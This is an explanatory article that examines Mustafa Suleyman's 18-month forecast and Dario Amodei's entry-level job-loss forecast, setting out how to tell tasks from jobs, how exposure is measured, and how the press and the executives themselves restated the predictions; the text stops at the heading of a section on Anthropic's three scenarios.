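# Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month forecast and other executives' predictions about AI and office jobs

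## What a forecast about office work has to specify

Since early 2025 the heads of several large companies have predicted how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will take over white-collar work, meaning paid desk or computer work such as law, accounting, marketing, management and programming. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told the US news site Axios in an interview for its column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei's forecast is about job losses and unemployment, while Suleyman's is about tasks and could come true without anyone losing a job.

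Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*), the division behind the Copilot assistant. He wants the division to build leading models of its own and rely less on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Angelo 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*). Both Suleyman and Amodei sell the technology whose effects they forecast.

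### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause or reconciling an account. A job is a paid position that combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, the US government's guide to the occupation, lists duties that include keeping records, computing taxes, checking a company's books for risks of fraud, suggesting ways to cut costs, and explaining the findings to managers and clients face to face. Some of the responsibility is legal. A company whose shares trade publicly must have a licensed accountant sign the reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, regardless of who or what prepared them.

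A task is fully automated when AI completes it to the required standard without a person doing any part of it, and anything less is assistance. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between better software that helps an accountant work faster and a system that handles customer inquiries in place of human agents.

The words "to the required standard" matter because a model can do most of a task correctly and still make mistakes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on bookkeeping work, grades each answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. It reports how many criteria a model meets and how often it gets a task wholly right. A reconciliation that meets 12 of its 14 criteria may save an accountant an hour, but somebody still has to find the two mistakes.

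Tasks and jobs are easy to mix up. *Fortune* ran Angelo's article on the Suleyman interview under a headline about "all white-collar work", but the article says "most tasks". *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Suleyman was saying AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months.

### From capability to unemployment

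A better AI model does not raise unemployment directly. The effect has to pass along a chain.

A forecast about office work has to specify which stage it predicts: capability, adoption, displacement or unemployment. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not any employer uses it that way. Adoption is employers' use of AI in daily work. It may lead to displacement, which is the loss of jobs, or of openings that employers would have filled, because AI does the work. Axios reports that Amodei and others fear employers will first stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with software. Unemployment rises only if the people affected are out of work and looking for it.

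A forecast can be right about one link in this chain and wrong about the next. For example, a hypothetical accountant works 40 hours a week at a ten-person firm that keeps the books for small companies. Her work includes the four kinds of task in the test by Benchek and colleagues. She spends 10 hours on data entry, posting bills, invoices and other transactions, and 8 on reconciliation, checking that two sources agree and explaining any differences. She spends another 6 on schedules and accruals, which include working out which unpaid costs belong to the month, and 4 on variance analysis, comparing actual figures with the budget. She spends the remaining 12 hours working with clients, checking colleagues' work and answering for the result.

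Suppose tests show that AI can do all four kinds of task to the required standard. AI can then do the work that fills 28 of her 40 hours, and anyone who predicted that it would be capable of most of her work was right, even if her week has not changed at all.

Whether it changes depends on the firm. In the standard economic model, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, an employer gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper, counting the cost of setting up the machine and checking its output. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) reports an argument by Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, that these fixed costs favor large firms and that adoption lags behind what the technology can do. So suppose this small firm uses AI only to sort transactions into categories. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the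 “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study of roughly this kind of use. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants, examined task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms, and found that accountants who used AI spent 8.5% less time on routine processing. The Journal of Accountancy puts the saving at about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. The figure is only a rough guide, because the tools date from 2025 or earlier and accountants who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. For the invented accountant, it comes to an eighth of the 28 hours that AI could do, so any prediction that AI would be doing most of her work by now was wrong.

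Ten accountants who each save 3.5 hours a week free 35 hours in total, close to one person's working week. When a colleague retires, the firm can leave the post empty, which counts as displacement even though nobody was dismissed. The firm could instead keep all ten and take on more clients, which is closer to what Choi and Xie saw. Murray reports that the AI users finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that they gave 55% more client support per week. If the firm keeps all ten, a forecast of job losses would be wrong even though the office had adopted AI.

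If the firm does leave the post empty, the graduate who would have filled it may take another job, go back to university or give up looking, and none of these adds to unemployment. The official US count includes only people who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, plus some who are waiting to be called back from a layoff. In November 2026 another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

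The number of jobs and the unemployment rate also come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, and they can give conflicting pictures of the job market. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that same month while the unemployment rate edged down to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described both figures as little changed, but over the year the rate fell from 4.5% while the labor force shrank by a million. People leave the labor force for many reasons unrelated to AI, but because their leaving can lower the unemployment rate, a falling rate is weak evidence that office jobs are safe. A rising rate in a recession would also be weak evidence that AI was taking them.

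### Exposure

Much of the research on AI and work reports "exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is being used to do, rather than capability or adoption as such. Researchers measure exposure in several ways. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) defines a task's exposure as the share of its content that current AI could perform, and warns that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome". *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines exposure by the working time that current AI could save.

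The most common test asks whether AI could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. In the version that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, which some researchers weight by working time:

exposure = (hours on task 1 × score 1 + hours on task 2 × score 2 + …) ÷ total hours

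If the invented accountant's data entry and variance analysis score 1, her reconciliations and schedules score 0.5, and everything else scores 0, her exposure is (10 + 4 + 4 + 3) ÷ 40, or about 53%. This does not mean AI can do 53% of her job, and even a high exposure score is compatible with no full automation. If each of the four kinds of task went exactly twice as fast, she would save 14 hours, but AI might not complete a single task alone.

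Anthropic's researchers have tried to bring the measure closer to practice by counting a task only if people use the company's own model, Claude, for it often enough at work. They give full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and the observed score was 33%. Legal limits, special software and the need for human checks all hold use back. For example, a model could in theory speed up authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, but the researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for this. However, the theoretical ratings reflect the models of early 2023, and the observed score leaves out every other company's AI.

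### Whose jobs

An entry-level job is one normally filled by someone starting a career. The predicted change in these jobs can differ greatly from the predicted change in all white-collar jobs, because a hiring freeze affects newcomers first and reduces total employment only slowly.

US accounting gives a sense of the proportions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024 and expects about 124,200 openings a year over the following decade, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left half of one year's openings unfilled, an applicant would find half as many vacancies, yet the number of accountants would fall by only about 3.5%. (Not all of these openings are entry-level, so the effect on beginners could be larger or smaller.)

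A forecast for one company also differs from a forecast for the whole country. Axios mentions that Microsoft was laying off 6,000 people in May 2025, about 3% of its staff. Had all of them been in the United States and stayed out of work, they would have made up less than a thousandth of the 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November 2026. A chief executive who predicts a smaller workforce at their own firm can also make that prediction come true. The people who leave may well find similar work elsewhere, and a national total would count only the net change.

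### Six parts of a checkable forecast

A conference slogan such as "AI: a new age of work" cannot be proved wrong, because it specifies no event, share, population, date or measure. It also has no verb, so it doesn't express a degree of confidence.

By comparison, another invented forecast has all six parts: "There is a 70% chance that in 2028 the United States will have at least 20% fewer accountants and auditors than in 2024, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count."

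| Part | Question it answers | In the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What will happen? | Employment falls |
| Share | By how much? | At least 20% |
| Population | Among whom? | Accountants and auditors in the United States |
| Date | By when? | 2028 |
| Measure | Which figure settles it? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, 1,579,800 in 2024 |
| Confidence | How sure is the forecaster? | 70% |

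Anyone can look up the count for 2028 and see whether it is below about 1.26 million. A forecast's specificity is how fully it states these six things. Specificity lets people tell whether a forecast came true, but it doesn't indicate how likely the forecast is to come true.

A forecast has to specify what its share measures, because a word like "most" could refer to hours or to kinds of task. AI could do 28 of the invented accountant's 40 hours of work, which is most of her time. But if those 28 hours cover four kinds of task and the other 12 cover six more, AI can do only four of her ten kinds of task.

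The measure has to fit the event. The unemployment rate cannot settle a forecast about tasks, as the example of the accountant's week shows. A survey might do better. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on one that asks European workers whether technology has removed some of their tasks or created new ones, though the question covers all technology, not just AI. The measure must also be sensitive enough to detect the event. Anthropic's researchers estimate that their comparison of more and less exposed workers could detect a gap in unemployment of roughly one percentage point, so it might miss a smaller effect. A very large effect would be hard to miss. The researchers calculate that US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job.

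A forecast with all six parts can still come true for the wrong reason. A deep recession could cut the number of accountants by a fifth even if AI had no effect. If the forecaster means that AI will be the cause, the event has to include that cause, and the measure has to include a comparison, for instance with occupations in which AI can do very little of the work.

Forecasts often give a range of dates. A forecast of "one to five years" cannot be proved wrong until the fifth year is over, however little has happened by the fourth.

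Executives tend to express their confidence in a forecast with a verb such as "could" or "will". A claim that something "could" happen is nearly impossible to refute, since an event that never happened may still have been possible. A claim that it "will" happen can turn out false, but it doesn't show how much doubt the speaker had. A probability is more useful than either once a forecaster has made a number of predictions, because readers can check whether about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance happened.

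## Suleyman's forecast and how he has restated it

The *Financial Times* released its interview with Suleyman in the second week of February 2026. ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) dates the release to Wednesday, February 11. The technology site TechSpot reproduces the *Financial Times*' post about the interview, which is dated February 12 and names the interviewer as Roula Khalaf, the newspaper's editor.

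According to 3DTested's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job*, Khalaf had asked Suleyman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not jobs. Her question followed a discussion of "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage between basic language models and AGI. People use "AGI" loosely, and Suleyman himself said in a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post that they use it more or less interchangeably with "superintelligence".

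He was more exact with Khalaf. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of the 21-minute video, reports that he split AGI into levels. "Professional-grade AGI" would do most of a regular professional's daily tasks. "Organizational AGI", which he expected in two or three years, would be teams of such systems that could run large institutions.

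Suleyman made his forecast about office work while explaining what he meant by professional-grade AI. He expected it to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He described white-collar work as work "where you're sitting down at a computer", such as that of a lawyer, an accountant, a project manager or "a marketing person", and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI within the next ...".

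In that answer, Suleyman applied the 12-to-18-month timeline only to his claim that AI would automate "most" tasks. His claim about AI's performance covered "most, if not all" tasks but had no date. ARY News combined the two and overstated his forecast, reporting that he expected AI to automate "most, if not all" white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

It is less clear whether the automation claim is about capability or adoption. Taken literally, "will be fully automated" means that offices such as law firms and accounting departments will actually hand the work over to AI. But Suleyman was explaining what a certain grade of AI would be able to do, so he may have meant only that AI could complete most of these tasks alone. The capability reading fits Khalaf's question better, and it would make the forecast easier to fulfill.

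"Most" is also vague because it could apply to white-collar work as a whole or to each of the four professions. If AI could do 80% of a marketer's tasks and 30% of a lawyer's, it might be able to do most white-collar tasks overall but not most of a lawyer's. Suleyman did not explain which he meant, and he did not specify a country or a measure.

### The deadline

Counting from February 12, 2026, Suleyman's range of 12 to 18 months runs from February 12, 2027 to August 12, 2027. The forecast can't be proved wrong until the later date.

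He spoke about the subject again on December 7, 2026, about two months before the earlier date in his forecast and eight months before the later one.

### Why he expected it so soon

Suleyman's main argument was about training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. By Stellar Moments' summary, he told Khalaf that it had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years and would grow another thousand-fold in the next three. He explained the reasoning more fully in June in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an episode of a podcast from the technology site The Verge (no relation of the news site The Decoder). He described the relationship between compute and test scores as "log-linear", which means that each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about the same amount:

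score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here *a* is a starting level and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. A trillion-fold increase over 15 years is 12 tenfold steps, or 0.8 steps a year, which means compute grew about 6-fold each year. Suleyman expected slightly faster growth, a thousand-fold increase in three years, which is one step a year. At that rate, compute would grow roughly 32-fold in 18 months, or one and a half steps. If every step adds the same gain, those 18 months would add an eighth of what the previous 15 years added.

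An eighth could be enough if models were already close to the professional standard when he spoke. Only tests on professional work can show whether they were, because the formula gives the slope of the line, not the level at which a contract review is good enough to send to a client.

The breadth of the trend is a better reason to take the forecast seriously. Suleyman pointed out on Decoder that the same general approach had worked for audio, images, text and code, so there is some reason to expect it to work for legal and financial documents too. But he was cautious in June, when he said that more compute "probably" brings "parity with human performance on many, many more tasks", which can still be well short of most tasks.

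His other main argument was that the change had already begun in software engineering. The Decoder quotes him as saying that engineers used AI-assisted coding for "the vast majority of their code production". According to Stellar Moments, their own work had shifted to reviewing, debugging and designing the overall structure of programs. He also cited Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux operating system, as someone who now generated code mainly with AI. On Decoder he said that coding had reached human parity within about six months. If a skilled and well-paid profession can change that fast, 18 months for the others does not sound absurd.

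Nilay Patel, the host of Decoder, who has a background in law, doubted that other professions would follow. He argued that a computer can check code by running it but can't check a legal brief that way, and a lawyer who makes a mistake in one can face serious trouble with a judge. Suleyman replied that running code is only part of checking it, because someone also has to judge whether other programmers can build on it and whether the app is the one the customer wanted. He said conversation has no automatic check either, yet chatbots had reached roughly human level by learning from how people used them. His own measure was the daily briefing that his AI assistant prepares from his messages and documents, which he considers better than what his chief of staff can produce.

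Patel did not accept that chatbots had reached human level. Suleyman's reply shows that AI can improve at work that no machine can grade, but users can be pleased with an answer that contains a mistake they haven't noticed, so it doesn't show that the work meets a professional standard. A court will probably be less forgiving of a flawed filing than a busy executive would be of a flawed briefing.

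Software engineering is also an imperfect example of "fully automated" work, because the engineers Suleyman described still reviewed and debugged what the AI wrote. If the task is "produce working code", a person was still doing part of it, and even the profession that had gone furthest had not reached full automation in February 2026. If drafting and reviewing are separate tasks, AI had fully automated the drafting. Whether the example counts for or against the forecast depends on how finely one divides the work.

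Suleyman also expected that every institution and person would be able to have an AI model suited to their requirements. In the remarks that Angelo quotes, he said that creating a new model would be "like creating a podcast or writing a blog". Customized models would help his case because a general model lacks information about a firm's clients, templates and house rules. Cheap customization would also reduce the fixed costs that, in Neil Thompson's view, make AI worthwhile for large firms before small ones. However, Suleyman gave no date for this, and a firm that can easily make its own model still has to find out whether the model does the work properly.

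### Microsoft's plan to build its own models

The newspaper also ran a written article with a headline about Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* summarizes it. Microsoft wanted "true self-sufficiency", which meant using its own training team and enormous data centers to build models as capable as any in the world.

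A new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 had made this possible. Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* reports that the contract lets Microsoft develop its own leading models and eventually pursue AGI by itself. Microsoft also kept a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to its models until 2032. A month later Suleyman launched a "superintelligence" team, and he acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that Microsoft would need several years to complete the transition.

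Suleyman told Khalaf that Microsoft's own model would arrive in 2026. In June the company released seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first flagship reasoning model, which Microsoft wants developers and companies to adapt to their own uses. On Decoder, he said its coding scores were roughly level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but that OpenAI's models still powered most of what Microsoft did. In December, according to Lichtenberg, he said Microsoft was two or three months behind the most advanced AI and stayed there on purpose because of the cost of being first.

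TechSpot reports that Microsoft expected professional-grade AGI to win it a large share of the business market. Microsoft hoped to sell this system, which was to automate the work of lawyers and accountants, to their employers. Suleyman also had to justify heavy spending on chips and staff, which would be easier if such a system seemed near. But someone in his position sees models and customer data long before the public does. His forecast is therefore somewhat informative, though outsiders would find it hard to separate that information from the sales pitch.

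### How the press changed the forecast

The *Financial Times* described the forecast accurately. Its post referred to "most of the tasks accountants, lawyers and other professionals currently undertake". The Decoder also kept "most" and "tasks" in its headline.

Other outlets changed the share of work affected, the predicted event, or both. *Fortune*'s headline changed the share to "all white-collar work". TechSpot printed the newspaper's post about tasks, but its opening paragraph changed the event to AI replacing "most white-collar jobs". TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* also changed the event, referring to AI replacing "job roles". TweakTown's *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs* changed both. So did 3DTested with "every white-collar job", although its first sentence says "most white-collar work".

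The last two headlines also used a weaker verb. Suleyman had said that AI "will" automate most of the tasks, while in the headlines AI "could" or "can" replace all of the jobs, which is a more alarming outcome but a less certain one.

The apparent deadline also began to move later. In May 2026 Fortune republished Angelo's article at a new web address. The February version had opened with "a recent conversation" between Suleyman and the *Financial Times*, which the new version placed "earlier this year", but the timeline was still 18 months. A reader counting from mid-May would have reached November 2027, three months after the real deadline. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months* carried nearly the same text.

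The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the forecast in its register of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry, *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), is dated May 16. The entry's AI-generated summary gives the period as 12 to 18 months without mentioning February, and applies it to human-level performance, for which Suleyman had given no date.

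In a piece published by the University of Technology Sydney on May 22 (UTS, 2026), a commentator wrote that the prediction was "getting another run" that week and calculated that the deadline was then 9 to 15 months away. But the commentator also described the forecast as being about AI completely absorbing people's jobs.

### "I said tasks"

Suleyman responded to this reading on Decoder, in the episode that Metacast's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026) lists under June 8. Patel read the February quotation aloud, took it to mean that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would have no jobs a year later, and asked whether that was still the timeline.

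Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks", which are not the same as jobs. He said labor economists divide a role into components, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint presentation. AI would automate more and more of these, he said, but that "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". People would spend less time on "narrow administrative menial tasks" and more on creative work and judgment.

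Patel objected that the original sentence made no distinction between tasks and sub-tasks, and that even as worded it implied the practice of law would look totally different within a year. Suleyman repeated the distinction, which he said was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times".

Suleyman was right that he said "tasks" in February, and tasks are not the same as jobs, but employers might still need fewer people if AI did those tasks. His remark about the *Financial Times* was unfair, since the newspaper had reported "tasks" correctly.

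But the June explanation is weaker than the February forecast in other ways. In June Suleyman spoke of work that people could do "faster and more efficiently", which describes assistance rather than full automation. His examples were also narrower. In February he was talking about most of what a lawyer or an accountant does at a computer, and much of that is neither menial nor administrative. An accountant uses judgment to decide whether a client's explanation for a missing payment is plausible, and a lawyer uses it to choose which argument to lead with. If AI reaches human level on "most, if not all" professional tasks, it should be able to do much of this work as well.

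He did not confirm the date either. Patel asked about the timeline twice, and both times Suleyman answered by distinguishing tasks from jobs. A little later he said people could "quibble" over whether the longer-term change would take a few years, a decade or 20 years, and here he included jobs and roles among the things AI would increasingly automate. So he did not rule out job losses, but he denied that he had predicted them for 2027.

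Press coverage treated the interview as a retreat. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* put the old and new quotations side by side. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, reported that Suleyman now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks instead of replacing their roles. "Backtracking" is an inaccurate description of his position on jobs, because the quoted forecast had not mentioned job losses, but a fairer one of his position on automation. Mousicos slightly overstates the shift, since Suleyman still said in June that AI would automate parts of the work and not merely help with them.

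When Patel asked whether political opposition to AI had changed how he talked about it, Suleyman said his beliefs had not changed in six months and pointed to a book he had written three years earlier about the dangers of the technology. His beliefs may well have stayed the same, but a person can describe the same belief more boldly to a business newspaper than to an interviewer who asks about public anger.

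### The December version

On December 7, 2026, Suleyman gave a new forecast at Fortune Brainstorm AI, a conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg quotes him as telling the *Fortune* editor Jeremy Kahn that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". Suleyman said this would happen "likely in '27, but certainly by '28".

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
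|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI fully automates tasks | AI automates parts of the work, which then goes faster | AI exceeds human-level performance |
| Share | Most | "More and more" | "Many, if not most" |
| Work covered | White-collar work at a computer, with four professions as examples | Emails, presentations, routine administration | Digital knowledge work |
| Date | By February to August 2027 | No date | Likely 2027, certainly by 2028 |
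| Confidence | "Will" | "Will increasingly" | "Likely" for 2027, "certainly" for 2028 |

Suleyman lowered the share of tasks in his forecast when he restated it. In February he said "most", which means more than half, but he later said "many, if not most". "Many" has no lower limit, and a forecaster could reasonably use it for 30% of tasks, so the restated forecast can come true without AI reaching half.

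Suleyman's December forecast is stronger than his February one in one way and weaker in another. In December he predicted that AI would exceed human-level performance, not just match it, as he had predicted in February. But he didn't mention automation in the December sentence. An AI could write better contracts than most lawyers and still make an occasional mistake serious enough that a lawyer has to read every contract.

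Lichtenberg calls the new forecast "slightly roomier" than the old one. If "by '28" means by the end of 2028, the final date moved back by more than 16 months, from August 12, 2027 to December 31, 2028, which is nearly as long as the original period. The two forecasts do not contradict each other, though, because the likely date of 2027 includes the original deadline. They also date different claims. The December forecast gives a date for the performance claim, which had none in February, and omits the dated claim about full automation.

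Suleyman stated his confidence more clearly in December than he had before, using "likely" for his best guess and "certainly" for his outer limit, although he gave no probability for either. His reasons were much the same. He said training runs with 1,000 times today's compute were already "baked into the system", and that language, code and mathematics had become capabilities that cost almost nothing to use.

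He also predicted that AI systems would be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". In June, he had said AI would leave people more time for judgment. If both statements are right, that division of labor may not last long.

Whether Suleyman's forecast comes true depends on which wording is used. Suppose that in August 2027 the accountant from the earlier example has an AI tool that prepares all her accounts work, 28 hours of it a week, and does it better than she would. Her firm still requires her to check everything before it goes to a client. The December forecast and the June explanation would both be correct for her, because she gets through the work faster. The February forecast would be wrong for her if it was about adoption, since a person still does part of every task. If it was about capability, it would be wrong if she regularly had to correct serious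 errors and right if she never found any, even though she would still spend part of every week checking.

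## Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei made his forecast more than eight months before Suleyman, and it was about jobs from the start. In an interview that Axios published on May 28, 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The fields at risk included technology, finance, law and consulting. Axios paraphrased the job-loss and unemployment figures but also quoted him describing a future in which AI has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The next day he warned on CNN that unemployment would jump sooner than politicians and businesses expected, according to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*.

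Counting from the day of publication, his range runs from May 28, 2026 to May 28, 2030. Just after the early date, in June 2026, unemployment was 4.2%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In November it was 4.0%. From there, it would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year to reach 10% by the end of the range, or by about 4.6 points a year to reach 20%.

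The unemployment rate can show whether the forecast was right about unemployment, but no official statistic measures the loss of entry-level jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people by occupation, so a trainee accountant and a senior one appear in the same total. People could therefore still disagree in 2030 about whether half of the entry-level jobs had gone.

### How the losses would happen

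Axios describes a sequence of events that Amodei and others fear. First, AI companies improve their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. Companies then shift from using AI to help people do their work to having it do the work itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's research showed that people mainly used AI for help, but Amodei expected the shift to happen in "as little as a couple of years or less". Meanwhile, the government says little and most workers pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders see how much they could save, and many of them stop creating jobs, stop filling vacancies and finally replace their existing staff with AI.

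Amodei singles out beginners because they do much of the work that AI learned to do first. Axios cites Aneesh Raman, an executive at the networking site LinkedIn, whose examples were junior software developers, as well as the junior paralegals and first-year lawyers who used to learn their trade by reviewing documents.

A firm can also cut entry-level jobs faster than any others without dismissing anyone. Suppose a consulting firm has 12 junior analysts. Each is promoted or leaves after three years, so four go every year. If the firm stops hiring, it will have half as many junior analysts after 18 months. The first part of Amodei's forecast could therefore come true quickly and with little news coverage, and the people who lost out would mostly be graduates who weren't hired.

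Graduates were already having trouble finding work when he spoke. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* cites a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, in which unemployment in April 2025 was close to 6% among graduates aged 22 to 27 and just above 4% across the whole workforce. But employers cut back on beginners in most slowdowns, whatever the cause, so this gap is weak evidence that the sequence had begun.

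The weakest step in the forecast is that companies would replace workers "almost overnight". Axios had talked to scores of chief executives, who were all trying to work out when and how AI could replace workers. That is good evidence of what they wanted to do, but not that they could all do it at once. If Neil Thompson is right that the fixed costs of AI favor large firms, small firms will follow later, and the losses will be spread over more years. Losses over a shorter period would raise unemployment much more, because people who lose their jobs in the same year compete for the same vacancies.

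### Whether the jobs and the unemployment add up

Half of the entry-level jobs would have to be a very large number of jobs to raise unemployment to 10–20% by themselves. The US unemployment figures for November 2026 (6.9 million people, or 4.0%) imply a labor force of roughly 170 million. Starting from 4.2%:

- 4.2% of 170 million is about 7 million unemployed people
- 10% is 17 million, or about 10 million more
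- 20% is 34 million, or about 27 million more

If this extra unemployment came only from lost entry-level office jobs, and each lost job left one person out of work, 10 to 27 million of those jobs would have to disappear. For that to be half of all entry-level office jobs, the country would need 20 to 54 million of them to begin with.

By the official count, there are about 1.58 million accountants and auditors at all levels. Reaching 20 million entry-level workers would take nearly 13 occupations of that size made up entirely of beginners, and reaching 54 million would take 34. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes 62.2% of US workers as knowledge workers, a broad group that includes call center agents. That is about 100 million people, and between a fifth and more than half of them would have to be in entry-level jobs to reach those totals.

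Eliminating half of entry-level knowledge jobs would not raise unemployment to 20% under any reasonable definition of "entry-level." If careers last 40 years, workers are spread evenly over them, and "entry-level" means the first five years, then an eighth of knowledge workers, or about 13 million people, are in entry-level jobs. Eliminating half of those jobs would raise unemployment from 4.2% to about 8%. If "entry-level" means the first ten years, the number of entry-level workers doubles and unemployment would reach nearly 12%.

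So the lower end of Amodei's range could just about be reached through losses among beginners alone, but the upper end would require experienced workers to lose their jobs in large numbers too. He didn't rule this out. Axios wrote of mass job losses across whole professions, "especially" at entry level. Office job losses would also spread to the restaurants and shops where office workers spend money. But some of the people who lost their jobs would find others or stop looking, so even more jobs would have to disappear to produce the same unemployment rate.

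### Later versions, from *60 Minutes* to the June essay

Amodei repeated the forecast on *60 Minutes* in November 2025. According to CBS News's summary, he thought AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and sharply raise unemployment. The summary did not include an unemployment rate or an earliest date. Quartz quotes him saying that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine there wouldn't be a significant effect on jobs. This condition makes the forecast harder to test, because if governments act and the jobs survive, he can say that the intervention worked.

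In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI (Amodei 2026). Lichtenberg reports that it describes AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones. The essay says this might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. His warning now extended well beyond entry-level workers and included low pay, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

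Amodei based his forecast on the pace of progress. If it continued, he wrote, AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most, though Axios also quotes him conceding that this was "not certain". Many economists have pointed out that personal computers and the internet brought similar predictions of mass unemployment, which did not come true. Amodei answers that those technologies replaced particular skills, so people could move to work that needed other ones, whereas AI that can do nearly all mental work would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to.

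He sounded more hopeful at an Anthropic briefing for the financial industry in New York on May 5, 2026, described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and they become about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of something in total when it becomes cheaper.

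He had not withdrawn the 2025 forecast, though. In a profile Bloomberg filmed around the same time, the interviewer asked whether he still stood by it. According to telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of*, he said he didn't know exactly but had "the same order of concern", and would not say whether the figure was still 50%.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He thought such loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote he returned to his May argument, writing that AI might advance too fast for the Jevons paradox and other familiar adjustments to keep up.

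The June essay gives no share of jobs, unemployment rate or date for this loss, so it is much less specific than the 2025 forecast. But it is more pessimistic about recovery. An economy can recover from 10% unemployment within a few years, as it does after a recession, but Amodei was now warning that this time it might not. He favored measures such as wage insurance for a temporary disruption, which pays part of the difference when people have to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he thought a large part of the workforce might need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income.

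Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework to go with the essay, in which the company is more cautious about forecasting than its chief executive was in 2025. It writes that it can't predict with confidence what AI will be able to do "even a few years from now", or how much displacement there will be. The framework has separate proposals for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks. At around 10%, Anthropic would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement. It wants these rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others.

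### Anthropic's three scenarios

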